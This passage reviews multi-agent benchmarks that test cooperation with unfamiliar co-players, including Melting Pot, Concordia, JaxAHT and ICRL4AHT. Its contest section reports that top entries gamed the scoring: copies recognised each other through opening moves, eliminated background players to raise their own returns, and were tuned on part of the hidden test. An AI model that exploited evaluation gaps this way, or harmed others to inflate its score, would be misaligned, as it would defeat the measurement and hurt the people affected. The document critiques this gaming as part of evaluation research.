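In Commons Harvest: Closed, V-MPO beat the other trained methods both in training and in the test. Players can defend a room of apples alone, so a good policy depends little on what others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish OPRE agents did worse than prosocial ones when each group played among themselves, but far better when they could take advantage of cooperators. In Clean Up, selfish V-MPO agents starved together because none of them cleaned, but did well when somebody else cleaned. A high return in a visitor scenario may therefore depend more on the hosts than on the visitor. Comparing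 several methods in the same scenario avoids this problem because they all have the same hosts.

On average, V-MPO came first in 2021, OPRE second and A3C third. In version 2.0, A3C (renamed ACB) came first, V-MPO second and OPRE third. Agapiou and colleagues think the order changed mainly because they added a component called PopArt, which keeps large differences in reward from disrupting learning. In 2021, only V-MPO had it. The ranking thus seems to depend on an implementation detail unrelated to how agents deal with unfamiliar partners.

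Selfish versions did better than prosocial ones on average in both studies. Clean Up was an exception both times, because only the prosocial versions learned to do clearly better than random. To do well throughout the suite, an agent would have to cooperate in some scenarios and act selfishly in others.

### The 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest in which other researchers designed agents for the suite. The contest used four substrates: Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest, an eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma, and Territory: Rooms, in which nine players claim walls that then give them rewards. Of the 73 teams that submitted agents, 23 reached the final evaluation.

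Teams could practise on 22 public scenarios and read the code of the background players. The final evaluation used 51 hidden scenarios. For ten days beforehand, teams could test their agents on 12 of these and adjust the agents based on the scores, so nearly a quarter of the final test had already influenced some entries. Eight of the 23 teams beat the best earlier baseline.

The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each substrate instead of training its agents. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes these rules in detail. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents preferred tokens that stand for defection. In Clean Up, they walked to the west wall and stood side by side. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the rest went to eat apples. In Territory: Rooms, each agent began by turning and firing its beam in a fixed sequence. An agent that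 saw a neighbour do anything else treated that neighbour as a stranger, and later attacked any strangers it could reach.

Another leading team's rule-based entry also formed a line in Clean Up and assigned jobs according to how many teammates were in it. Another, which combined trained networks with preset strategies, used opening moves in Territory: Rooms to recognise its own agents. Independent draws prevent a population from fixing roles in advance, but copies of one program can still recognise each other and assign roles once the episode has started. This counts as adapting to the situation, but it works only among copies of the same program.

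Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high focal returns often left the background players with low returns, especially when the agents followed hand-written rules. In one video from Territory: Rooms, two focal agents eliminate the only background player and then share the territory.

The scoring rewarded this behaviour because the organisers ranked teams by focal return alone, even though they defined cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare. Suppose eight focal players and one stranger would each earn 10 points. If the focal players eliminate the stranger and take its territory, but the fight destroys 4 points' worth of it, they share 86 points and average 10.75. Their score rises, although the total falls from 90 to 86 and the stranger earns nothing. Leibo and colleagues had already proposed reporting the background players' returns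 as a secondary measure, which would have revealed the harm. The contest organisers examined these returns only after the ranking and now recommend several measures of welfare.

They also regret averaging over substrates. The top two teams did extremely well in a few substrates and badly in others, so a high rank did not mean that a team's agents did well in all four.

### A reanalysis of the contest scores

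The organisers had labelled each hidden scenario with its cooperative demands, such as reciprocity or following a convention. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used these labels to estimate which abilities explained each entry's scores. They started with 16 demands, removed three duplicates and kept only the seven that were associated with lower scores, reasoning that a real demand should make a scenario harder.

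For each entry, their model estimates an ability θⱼ for each demand j and a "base chance" ρ, which takes the place of the ability when a demand is absent. If a scenario makes k of the seven demands, which form the set D, the expected score is

$$\rho^{\,7-k}\prod_{j\in D}\theta_j.$$

The table applies this formula to the published estimates for one entry from the winning team and one from a lower-ranked team.

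| | Team 1 (winner) | Team 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Base chance | 0.837 | 0.803 |
| Ability to reciprocate | 0.416 | 0.705 |
| Ability as a visitor | 0.974 | 0.635 |
| Expected score with none of the seven demands | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Expected score when only reciprocity is needed | 0.14 | 0.19 |

By these estimates, the winner did better where none of the seven demands applied and worse where agents had to reciprocate. Tešić and colleagues found that higher-scoring entries generally had a higher base chance, while some lower-scoring ones were better at reciprocating and following conventions. They conclude that leading teams may have exploited gaps in the evaluation by gaining much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation.

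The base chance is weak evidence for this conclusion. It enters the formula once for every absent demand, and most scenarios have few of the seven demands, so a successful entry is likely to have a high base chance whatever the reason for its success. A scenario with none of the seven may also need cooperation, because the researchers removed six other demands that were not associated with lower scores. A cooperative demand could have been removed because most entries met it well.

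The model also leaves out the substrate, as Tešić and colleagues acknowledge, so the winner's low estimate for reciprocity may largely reflect its habit of defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its estimate as a visitor is close to the maximum, so the model's estimates do not imply that it is weak among strangers in general, though a visitor can also do well by exploiting its hosts. The winners' code and the background players' low returns are better evidence that the contest rewarded uncooperative behaviour, and neither depends on the model.

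### Do the background agents represent real strangers?

Melting Pot's designers choose how the unfamiliar agents behave, so the tests arguably cover only the designers' idea of an unfamiliar agent. Many of the bots follow a single strategy more consistently than most people would. Some always cooperate, and others cooperate until one player defects and then defect against everyone for the rest of the episode. The contest's hidden scenarios varied the same types of bot and the numbers of players, and Trivedi and colleagues suspect that these scenarios were more like the public ones than intended. A team could therefore prepare for the hidden scenarios by studying the public bots.

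How unfamiliar a bot is also depends on the method being tested. In one King of the Hill scenario, the background team had trained with V-MPO and the ordinary reward, so V-MPO agents faced bots from another run of their own method, while A3C agents faced bots from a different method. V-MPO agents roughly drew with this team, averaging −3.2 on a scale from about −1,000 to 1,000, and A3C agents averaged −969.5. These scores don't separate familiarity from skill, however. A3C agents also averaged −895.0 against bots trained with A3C and a different reward, so they may simply have played badly.

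The objection applies more to successes than to failures. An agent that earns little among unconditional cooperators has failed with some of the easiest possible partners, so there is little reason to expect it to do better with people. A success is evidence only that the agent copes with bots like these, in roughly the proportions the designers chose. Using agents built by other teams would widen both the range of behaviour and the range of people deciding what a stranger is like, while adding more bots by the same designers would widen only the range of behaviour.

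### Concordia: the same design for language-model agents

The 2024 Concordia contest used other teams' agents in this way. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the Melting Pot design for agents based on large language models. The agents write their intended actions, and a "game master" determines what happens and tells each agent what it observes.

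The five substrates are social situations rather than maps. In them, friends choose a pub, merchants haggle over fruit, workers decide whether to strike, villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and contestants in a reality show play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. As in Melting Pot, the tested agents may be in the majority or the minority. The organisers based the background players on familiar kinds of human behaviour, including naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation.

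All agents used the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so teams with more money could not win by using a better one. The 25 competing teams submitted only the code around the model, which could store memories, do calculations and select the information the model received. This also meant that no agent learned through reinforcement learning, unlike the baselines in Melting Pot.

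The final evaluation had two stages. Agents first met hidden background players made by the organisers. In the second stage, the five best agents (six, according to another part of the paper) also served as co-players for one another. These co-players did not come from the benchmark's designers, which partly answers the objection to Melting Pot. But they all used the same model and had qualified by doing well with the designers' own players, so they were probably more alike than strangers from independent sources would be. Neither benchmark tests agents with human co-players.

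The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from the lowest to the highest score theoretically possible in each scenario. The highest score may be unreachable with a co-player that does not adapt, whereas Melting Pot's exploiters, when they work, show what is achievable with a particular set of co-players. The average therefore does not show how much of the shortfall was due to the agents. Comparing agents with one another avoids this problem, and only five did significantly better than a simple "rational" baseline agent.

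Smith and colleagues labelled what each scenario demanded of agents before the contest began, so the results could not influence the labels. Agents did worse in scenarios where they needed to persuade others, follow conventions, negotiate, coordinate or discourage antisocial behaviour. Each of these demands lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Persuasion was the main ability that separated the best agents from the rational baseline.

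For the test, the organisers changed the time and place of each story and the number of participants as well as the co-players, whereas Melting Pot keeps the substrate familiar. Several teams reported much higher scores in development than in the final evaluation, and Smith and colleagues suggest that these teams' agents may have overfitted to particular scenarios. The drop could come from the new stories, the new co-players or both. Testing the same agents in a familiar story with new co-players, and in a new story with familiar ones, would separate the two effects.

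The choice of model also limits the results. Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, and it sometimes produced text that had little to do with the situation. Some low scores may therefore reflect an agent losing track of the story, which could also have happened with familiar partners.

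## JaxAHT and ICRL4AHT: standard sets of unfamiliar teammates

Researchers who test agents with unfamiliar teammates have usually made those teammates themselves, which makes scores from different papers hard to compare. Two benchmarks from 2026 supply standard sets. JaxAHT offers scripted, learned and human-derived teammates in three games. ICRL4AHT, which Jing and colleagues built partly on JaxAHT's code, uses one game, with learned teammates for training and scripted ones for testing. Both benchmarks test one controlled agent at a time, whereas N-agent ad hoc teamwork varies the number of controlled agents. Their players all share one reward, so there are no conflicts of interest like those between Melting Pot's focal and background populations.

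### Foraging, cooking and Hanabi

JaxAHT's first game, Level-Based Foraging, places players and food on a grid and gives each player and each piece of food a level. Players who try to pick up a piece succeed if their levels add up to at least the level of the food (*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, 2020). *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) used a 7 × 7 grid with two players and three pieces of food, and set the levels so that every piece needs both players. The main difficulty is then for both players to go to the same piece at the same time.

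In Overcooked, two cooks put three onions in a pot, fetch a plate, collect the soup and deliver it for 20 points. An episode lasts 400 steps. JaxAHT includes five kitchens, which differ in how much the cooks need each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook has everything needed to make soup, so two cooks who ignore each other can still do well. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can finish a soup alone.

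The third game is Hanabi, in which players see one another's cards but not their own and exchange a limited number of hints. JaxAHT also has a smaller version with three colours and three ranks.

### Scripted, learned and human-derived teammates

The scripted teammates in foraging and Overcooked follow simple plans, and each plan calls for a different partner.

| Game | Teammate | What it does | What a good partner does |
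|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | Sequential | Fixes an order for the food before the episode starts | Works out the order and follows it |
| Foraging | Greedy | Chooses the next piece as it goes, such as the one closest to itself | Heads for the same piece |
| Foraging | Entitled | Waits until its partner is next to the food, then joins in | Moves first |
| Overcooked | Onion | Fills the pots with onions | Plates and delivers the soup |
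| Overcooked | Plate | Plates and delivers the soup | Fills the pots |
| Overcooked | Independent | Does every job | Shares the work and keeps out of the way |

Variants of the three foraging types make 12 strategies in all. Two Entitled players would each wait for the other until the episode ended, so a teammate's score when paired with a copy of itself can be a poor measure of its competence. The Hanabi set has eight rule-based players, including one that gambles when the deck is empty.

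Some of the learned teammates come from ordinary IPPO training. Others come from methods that train teammates to differ, such as BRDiv, which trains pairs of agents to do well together and badly with members of other pairs.

The human-derived teammate in Overcooked imitates recordings of people. For foraging, JaxAHT recruited 180 people, who each played eight recorded games with a bot. It removed participants who idled too often, made too many failed moves or scored zero in at least five games, which left 1,299 of 1,440 games. This filter removes people who were not trying, but may also remove hesitant players and people who happened to get awkward bots. JaxAHT then trained an agent to earn reward while staying close to how the remaining people played.

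### Checking that the teammates are competent and different

*JaxAHT* describes three checks on the set. The first estimates the best return that any partner can reach with each teammate. The researchers trained a separate PPO agent with each teammate (PPO is the single-agent method that IPPO applies to every agent), tested every trained agent with every teammate, and took each teammate's highest return. For some scripted foragers, they could write an optimal partner by hand.

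The same tests produce a *cross-play matrix*, with one row per teammate and one column per trained partner. The invented figures below show each partner's return with a teammate as a share of the best known return with that teammate.

| Teammate | Partner trained with Onion | Partner trained with Plate | Partner trained with Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onion | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Plate | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
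| Independent | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

High values on the diagonal and low values elsewhere mean that each teammate needs its own kind of partner. A second Onion cook with slightly different habits would have nearly the same row as the first and would add little to the test. Wang, Nativi and colleagues used such a matrix to discard redundant candidates, which left 9 to 13 test teammates per task. In JaxAHT's matrices, the diagonal values are generally the highest, but some groups of teammates, especially those trained with PPO, also do well with one another's partners. An average over all teammates therefore gives extra weight to whatever those groups have in common.

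Test partners can act differently and still play best with the same teammate, so in *ZSC-Eval*, a toolkit for choosing test partners, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compare these best teammates, called best responses, instead of the partners themselves. They describe each best response by how often certain events, such as picking up a plate, occur when it plays, and calculate the determinant of the matrix of dot products between these descriptions. For two descriptions scaled to length 1, with dot product *c*, the determinant is 1 − *c*². It is 1 if the best responses have nothing in common, 0.36 if *c* = 0.8, and 0 if they are identical. Choosing the set with the largest determinant therefore avoids partners with duplicate best responses.

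A teammate can pass both of JaxAHT's return-based checks and still be a bad test. For example, it might work well with its own best response but stop cooperating as soon as a partner does anything else. Its best reachable return would be high, and its row in the matrix would have one high value and many low ones, as the check requires. Wang, Nativi and colleagues show that training teammates to do badly with other partners encourages such sabotage. In their demonstration, either player can end a short game at a loss, and a teammate trained this way was almost certain to do so in more than a third of the 341 possible situations. BRDiv, which supplies some of JaxAHT's test teammates, has a similar training goal. An agent that scores low with one of these teammates may have missed a convention, or it may have set off a shutdown it could not have foreseen. To tell these apart, a check would have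 to start from situations that arise with other partners and measure the best return still reachable from there.

JaxAHT's last check is whether the teammates really behave differently, since a low value off the diagonal might mean only that a trained partner fails after a trivial change in its teammate. The researchers trained a network to identify each teammate and its best response from a recording of their play. When they plotted the network's internal summaries of games in Coordination Ring, another Overcooked kitchen, the pairs formed largely separate clusters.

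This shows that the pairs are distinguishable, but the recordings include the best response's actions as well as the teammate's. Two best responses trained separately with the same teammate might also form separate clusters because they learned to act differently. Training two best responses for each teammate would show how much of the separation comes from the teammates.

### Scoring an agent against the best response

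Low returns can come from a bad agent or from a weak teammate. JaxAHT therefore uses a score from ZSC-Eval, the *best-response-normalised return*. Let J(π, k) be the average return of agent π with teammate k, and let BR(k) be the best response to k. Then

$$\text{score}(\pi,k)=\frac{J(\pi,k)}{J(\mathrm{BR}(k),k)}.$$

Suppose a slow cook can earn at most 60 points with any partner, while a skilled cook can earn 240. Two agents play with both cooks.

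| Teammate | Best possible return | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow cook | 60 | 54 (score 0.90) | 24 (score 0.40) |
| Skilled cook | 240 | 144 (score 0.60) | 192 (score 0.80) |
| Average | – | 99 (score 0.75) | 108 (score 0.60) |

If one paper tested A with the slow cook and another tested B with the skilled one, A's 54 points would look poor beside B's 192, although A came closer to the best possible result. Even when both agents meet both cooks, B has the higher average return, which measures how much soup the team makes. A has the higher average score, which measures how well an agent adjusts to each teammate. The rankings differ because losing 6 points with the slow cook lowers the score as much as losing 24 with the skilled one.

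Normalising returns can reveal patterns that are hard to see in the raw values. Wang, Zhang and colleagues divided their test partners into a stronger and a weaker half and found that existing methods had lower normalised scores with the stronger half, although one would expect raw returns to be higher with stronger partners.

Unlike Melting Pot's score, this score has no lower reference point, such as a random agent's return. If an Independent cook can earn 120 points alone and 200 with an ideal partner, a partner that stands in a corner scores 0.6. A high score with a self-sufficient teammate is therefore little evidence of cooperation.

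An average score of 1 may also be impossible, because a best response is built for a teammate known in advance. Wang, Nativi and colleagues give the example of two agents that each take one of two objects at the same moment and succeed only if they take different ones. One possible teammate always takes the first object and another always takes the second. An agent that doesn't know which teammate it has succeeds half the time on average, whatever it does. If the same pair played ten rounds, the agent could guess in the first, learn which teammate it has, and respond correctly in the other nine. It would average 9.5 successes out of 10, because its first guess would be wrong half the time.

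Some evidence suggests that scores with artificial teammates can predict results with people. Wang, Zhang and colleagues ranked five training methods by how well their agents did with people, and separately by how well they did with each of three kinds of artificial partner. The table shows how closely the rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order.

| Artificial partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
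|---|---|---|
| Partners selected by ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Networks trained to imitate people | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Agents trained by self-play | 0.70 | 0.10 |

With five methods, swapping two neighbours in the order lowers the agreement from 1 to 0.9, so only the larger differences mean much. Notably, though, imitations of people did no better than partners made without human data. JaxAHT uses different teammates, so its agreement with human results is still unknown.

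### When agents beat the upper bound

The best response in the formula is only an estimate. In JaxAHT's experiments, some agents earned more with a test teammate they had never met than did any of the partners trained to provide the upper bound for that teammate. For example, if the estimated best return is 160 and an agent earns 176, its score is 1.10, even though no score could exceed 1 if the estimate were the true maximum.

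JaxAHT suggests that experience with varied teammates helped these agents, while a partner that learns from scratch with one difficult teammate can get stuck. Training time may be another reason. Each best response trained for 10 million steps, while the agents in the main comparison trained for at least 30 million, though divided among many teammates. Training the best responses for longer would help distinguish between the two explanations.

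For the main comparison, the researchers raised each bound to the highest return that any agent had reached. In the example, the bound becomes 176, and the score of an agent that earns 120 drops from 0.75 to 0.68 even though it plays no differently. A score of 1 means "as good as the best partner found so far", so a stronger method found later can lower every other agent's score. Raising a bound doesn't change how the agents rank with that teammate, but it can change how they rank on average, because a bound that is too low gives the teammate too much weight. Melting Pot's exploiters had the same weakness.

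### Comparing methods after equal tuning

The results of learning methods depend strongly on settings such as the size of each update. JaxAHT runs whole training programs on graphics processors, which makes it practical to try many settings. Its developers estimate that 300 training runs of one method took about two hours instead of 202. They sampled 140 combinations of settings for each method on each of five tasks, except for one method, which had only 90 possible combinations.

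They chose the best settings with validation teammates that appeared neither in training nor in the final test, so no method could gain an advantage by being tuned to the test teammates. They then trained each method with five random seeds. However, the validation teammates were all learned, so the tuning favoured settings that suit learned teammates over those that suit scripted or human-derived ones.

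ROTATE, CoMeDi and Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) were the strongest methods overall, and each came first on at least one task. FCP trains several teams by self-play, saves them at different stages and uses the saved agents as training teammates. CoMeDi adds teammates one at a time, each with conventions that the earlier ones do not share, and tries to prevent sabotage. ROTATE keeps creating competent teammates that the current agent does badly with, then trains the agent with all of them.

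In their own study, Wang, Nativi and colleagues had found ROTATE best on five of six tasks. The two studies differ in tasks, teammates and tuning, so the reason for the different results is unclear. JaxAHT suggests that earlier comparisons controlled computing time less carefully, which would help explain why the simple FCP did better than expected.

Some of the learned test teammates come from the same methods that the study compares, so some agents faced teammates from a familiar source. COLE, often the weakest method, did best with IPPO teammates. In the ROTATE study, FCP did especially well with IPPO teammates, which resemble those it trains with. A single average therefore may not show whether an agent copes with new kinds of teammate or mainly with familiar ones.

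The researchers also tested whether modelling the teammate explicitly helps. They compared plain PPO with LIAM and MeLIBA, which add a module that summarises the teammate's behaviour so far, much as POAM does. All three used networks with memory, so even plain PPO could learn to recognise a teammate.

| Task | Effect of adding a teammate model |
|---|---|
| Foraging, both grids | Little or none |
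| Small Hanabi | Both models did markedly worse than PPO |
| Overcooked, Cramped Room | Both models did better than PPO |
| Overcooked, Coordination Ring | MeLIBA did better than PPO |

JaxAHT explains this by the roles in Overcooked. The best partner for a cook who carries onions is very different from the best partner for one who delivers soup, so it helps to know which cook the agent is working with. Where memory is enough, the extra training goal may only hinder the agent. This is plausible, and it fits the earlier finding that POAM's teammate model helped least in battles where mixing teams did little harm. But the games differ in many other ways, and only two of the five tasks were kitchens. The paper is also inconsistent about which agents benefit. According to one caption, only those trained with CoMeDi's more varied teammates do, but according to the text, those trained with FCP's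 do too.

### ICRL4AHT: learned teammates in training, scripted ones in the test

ICRL4AHT tests *in-context reinforcement learning*, in which a network's weights stay fixed during the test. The network receives a record of its recent play as input and can improve only by using that record. In principle, this suits ad hoc teamwork, because the record contains evidence about the teammate.

The game is OvercookedV2, a harder version of Overcooked. Each cook sees only a 5 × 5 area, and the customer's order is one of two recipes. A correct dish earns 20 points and brings a new order, while a wrong dish loses 20. In some kitchens, a cook must press a button to see the order, and each press deducts 5 points.

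The benchmark has 80 learned teammates for training, which come from FCP, CoMeDi, BRDiv and a variant of BRDiv. For each teammate, the researchers trained a new PPO agent to play with it and recorded the agent's progress. They tested two main methods that learn from these records. Algorithm Distillation (AD) learns to predict what the improving PPO agent did next, in the hope that it will reproduce the improvement with a new teammate. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) learns to predict what the fully trained agent would have done.

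The test uses four families of scripted teammates, with five variants each. The table lists them from least to most able to work alone.

| Family | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Recipe-aware | Finds out the order and cooks accordingly, but may idle or choose a wrong ingredient |
| Territory | Stays in one part of the kitchen; some modes block passages, hoard items or do almost nothing |
| Assembly line | Carries ingredients, or plates and delivers, or switches between the two |
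| Utility-greedy | Scores eight possible jobs and does the one with the highest score |

The cooks in the last family follow a simple script that picks the task with the highest score. By default, fetching a plate is worth 5 and fetching an ingredient 4, minus 0.5 for each step of distance. If the plates are six steps away and the ingredients two, the scores are 5 − 3 = 2 and 4 − 1 = 3, so the cook fetches an ingredient. A small bonus for the previous choice keeps the cook from switching tasks constantly.

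ICRL4AHT has two tracks, both of which test agents with scripted teammates. The first uses six kitchens that the agents trained in. The second uses two new kitchens, each a modified version of a training kitchen. In one, the pot and the serving area have swapped places.

### Comparison with a random agent

Each test lasts 100 episodes per teammate. The table shows the average returns over the four families.

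| Track | Kitchen | AD | DPT | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New teammates | Coord simple | 12.5 | 12.5 | 7.7 |
| New teammates | Coord ring | 13.0 | 13.0 | 11.6 |
| New teammates | Test simple | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.4 |
| New teammates | Demo simple | 13.0 | 13.0 | 12.4 |
| New teammates | Demo wide | 5.5 | 9.1 | 0.2 |
| New teammates | Test wide | −7.9 | −15.9 | 0.0 |
| New teammates and kitchen | Asymmetric, order shown on the right | 4.4 | 13.2 | 11.7 |
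| New teammates and kitchen | Cramped, pot at the bottom | 0.8 | 0.6 | 4.3 |

Jing and colleagues conclude that the methods often do worse than a random agent. This is clearest in the new kitchens, where AD averaged 2.6, DPT 6.9 and the random agent 8.0. AD scored below the random agent in seven of the eight combinations of kitchen and family, and DPT in three. In the familiar kitchens, the methods did hardly better than the random agent with new teammates, but usually no worse. AD averaged 8.1 there, while DPT and the random agent both averaged 7.4. AD scored below the random agent in 5 of 24 combinations and DPT in 4, nearly all of them in Test wide. (The paper's text gives other averages for this track, which appear to come from the wrong columns of its table.)

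In several kitchens, the return depends almost entirely on the teammate. With utility-greedy cooks, AD and DPT both earned exactly 40.0 in the first four kitchens of the table, and the random agent earned between 35.2 and 40.0. The cook evidently does nearly all the work, whoever its partner is. With the recipe-aware and territory families, AD and DPT both earned 0.0 in the same four kitchens. In Coord simple, they still did better than the random agent, which lost about 5 points per episode, the penalty for pressing the button once.

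Best-response references would show whether those zeros are failures. A partner may be able to earn a good return by working around a lazy or obstructive cook, or 0 may be close to the highest possible return. In the two wide kitchens, even the utility-greedy cooks earned almost nothing with a random partner, so the scripts may not work properly there, as happened on one of MARL-BattleGrounds' maps.

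Negative returns do not mean that an agent is less skilled than a random one. A random agent rarely finishes a dish, so it rarely delivers a wrong one. Suppose instead that an agent delivers the same dish *n* times per episode without checking the order. Half the time the first dish is right and a new order arrives. Otherwise every dish is wrong, because the order changes only after a correct delivery. The expected return is

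$$E_n=\tfrac12\,(20+E_{n-1})+\tfrac12\,(-20n),\qquad E_0=0.$$

This gives 0 for one dish, −10 for two and −25 for three. DPT's worst result, −23.4 with recipe-aware cooks in Test wide, is what one would expect from an agent that cooks about three dishes and ignores the order. Jing and colleagues instead suggest that the agents interfered with their teammates. Counting wrong deliveries would help decide between these explanations.

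### Adaptation or an extreme change of partner

An agent may earn a low return with scripted teammates because it failed to adapt, or because its fixed habits suit learned teammates better. Jing and colleagues argue that success with their scripted teammates requires real inference, since the scripted and learned teammates typically choose different actions in more than half of all situations. But two teammates can act differently and still have the same best partner, as ZSC-Eval's selection method assumes. The difference in actions does show that switching from learned to scripted teammates is a large change, and Yu and colleagues' Hanabi results suggest that any agent that does not adapt would score badly after such a change.

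The change in returns during a test is better evidence about adaptation. An agent that learns about its teammate should do better in the last 20 episodes than in the first 20. For both AD and DPT, the average difference was small. However, the difference would also be small for an agent that recognises its teammate within the first episode, or for one whose teammate always earns 40 points alone.

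Another experiment paired AD and DPT with learned teammates they had not trained with. Returns in familiar kitchens were moderately higher than with scripted teammates, but still rose little over the episodes, so the extreme change of partner is not the only reason the agents failed to adapt. The results suggest that AD and DPT play in a fairly fixed way, which works somewhat better with teammates like those they trained with.

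Several changes failed to solve the problem. Jing and colleagues gave the methods the teammate's actions as input, enlarged the networks from 4 to 12 layers and trained them for five times as many steps, and tried a network with recurrent memory. They also tested AMAGO, a method that learns to maximise reward instead of predicting actions. AMAGO averaged 8.3 with new teammates and 3.4 in the new kitchens.

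The training records may be part of the cause. Each covers about 146 episodes, but by default the networks receive only 500 steps at a time, or about five episodes, which show little improvement to imitate. Windows of up to 10,000 steps helped somewhat, but not enough to change the result in the hardest kitchens. The way the records were chosen may also matter. During each PPO run, 1,024 copies of the kitchen ran in parallel, and the researchers kept the records from the 128 with the best combination of final return and improvement. Since the copies shared one learning agent, this partly selects for bad luck early and good luck late, which no network can learn to reproduce.

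The second track gives less evidence about adaptation because it changes the teammates and the kitchen together. Testing learned teammates in the new kitchens would show how much the kitchen matters. The agents also trained in only one version of each kitchen, so training gave them no incentive to learn that pots and serving areas can move.

Other benchmarks are designed to rule out causes of low scores other than poor teamwork. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes tests that pair an AI model with a scripted teammate. The model first does each task alone, with all the facts, and only the tasks it passes count towards its score. It then works with a well-behaved teammate, and finally with one that causes a problem, such as withholding a key fact. If the model does worse with the second teammate, the drop is easier to attribute to how it handles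 the problem. In ICRL4AHT, results with held-out learned teammates partly serve the same purpose as those with the well-behaved teammate.

*ConventionPlay* (2026) uses test partners that require the agent to adapt. Each partner can follow some conventions but not others, so the agent has to try conventions to find out which ones work. The ten-round version of the two-object game is the simplest case of this. An agent that ignores earlier rounds averages 5 successes over the two possible teammates, while one that learns from the first round averages 9.5, so any average clearly above 5 is evidence of adaptation.

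## A worked design: rebuilding the navigation task as a test of generalisation

Non-Cooperative Navigation trains and tests its agents with the same bodies and the same co-players, so its scores don't measure how well the agents would cope with new bodies or co-players. The illustrative redesign below would measure that, though all the scores given for it are invented. Its arithmetic assumes the physics of the original particle environment and treats the accelerations published by Wu and colleagues as the strength of a push.

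### One agent per landmark

In the published task, agents can share a landmark, so they often don't need to agree on who goes to which landmark. Two agents within a distance r of the same landmark are at most 2r apart. Normal and Tiny collide when their centres are less than 0.14 apart, so a reward radius below 0.07 prevents sharing between any two of the published bodies. The redesign adds smaller bodies, so it uses a radius of 0.05.

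A smaller target is harder to stop on. One push carries an agent with acceleration *a* a total of 0.04*a* units, so an agent that starts at rest can stop only at points on a grid with that spacing. At worst, the landmark is in the middle of a grid square, 0.028*a* from the nearest of these points. This distance is within the new radius for accelerations up to about 1.7, which covers every body in the design.

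The rewards need a small change too. Agents in the particle world can overlap slightly, and the 10 points for reaching a landmark outweigh the 5-point penalty for a collision, so two agents could still gain by sharing a landmark. The redesign gives the landmark reward only to an agent that is not touching another agent. It also places four landmarks in every episode, at least 0.3 apart, whether there are three agents or four. Conflicts remain common, because three randomly placed agents each start with a different nearest landmark in at most 37.5% of episodes.

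### Crossing bodies with the fourth agent

The published hard scenario adds a body and a new kind of behaviour at once. A crossed design varies the two factors separately and tests every combination. The first factor is which bodies the three controlled agents have.

| Bodies | Sizes | Accelerations |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.08, 0.08, 0.08 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 |
| Published spread | 0.06, 0.08, 0.10 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 |
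| Wide spread | 0.05, 0.08, 0.11 | 0.7, 1.0, 1.3 |

All three sets have the same average size and acceleration, so a wider spread does not also make the agents larger or faster on average. Each episode pairs sizes with accelerations at random, which separates the effects of the two.

The second factor is the fourth agent, which is absent, stationary, random, scripted to seek landmarks, frozen or learning. When present, its size is always 0.08 and its acceleration is always 1.0. Three sets of bodies and six options for the fourth agent make 18 conditions.

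| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Absent and stationary | The effect of one more obstacle |
| Stationary and random | Unpredictable movement without a goal |
| Random and scripted seeker | Movement towards a goal, and competition for landmarks |
| Scripted seeker and frozen | Hand-written rules as against learned behaviour |
| Frozen and learning | Adaptation by the fourth agent during training |

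A frozen agent may be a better navigator than the script, so for a fair comparison the two should take about the same time to reach a landmark when alone. A seeker that heads for an empty spot instead of a landmark would separate the effect of purposeful movement from the effect of competition. When the fourth agent learns, the score should still count only the other three.

Crossing the factors also shows whether they interact. Suppose that the controlled agents earn these average returns:

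| Bodies | Stationary fourth agent | Scripted seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 90 | 78 |
| Wide spread | 84 | 60 |

The wide spread lowers performance by 6 points beside a stationary agent and by 18 beside a seeker. The 12-point difference is the interaction between the spread and the other agent's behaviour. It might arise because slow agents lose races for landmarks, which matters only when another agent is competing for them. The published task has only one set of bodies, so it can't be used to measure this interaction.

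### Splitting co-players and bodies

Training a separate policy for each of the 18 conditions shows what a method can learn. Testing generalisation requires co-players and bodies that were absent from training. It also requires a validation set for choosing settings, so that nobody tunes a method on the test set.

| Kind of co-player | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted, goes to the nearest landmark | 6 | 2 | 5 |
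| Frozen, trained by IPPO | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Scripted, follows another agent | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Scripted, visits landmarks in a fixed order | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Frozen, trained with a larger collision penalty | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Ten of the 20 test co-players come from familiar sources, with new settings or random seeds, and ten are of new kinds. The two groups support different claims, so their results need separate averages. The validation set includes a new kind that does not appear in the test set, because tuning only on familiar kinds would favour methods that specialise in them.

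Changing the reward is a convenient way to make frozen agents differ. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) produced varied partners for a cooking task by changing how much weight each agent gave to other agents' rewards and to penalties. Saved versions from one training run tend to resemble each other, so they all belong in the same set.

The bodies need a similar split.

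| Set | Size and acceleration |
|---|---|
| Training | Sizes 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10 with accelerations 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, except the two pairs held out below |
| Validation | 0.07 with 1.1; 0.09 with 0.9 |
| Test: interpolation | 0.07 with 0.9; 0.09 with 1.1 |
| Test: new combinations | 0.06 with 0.8; 0.10 with 1.2 |
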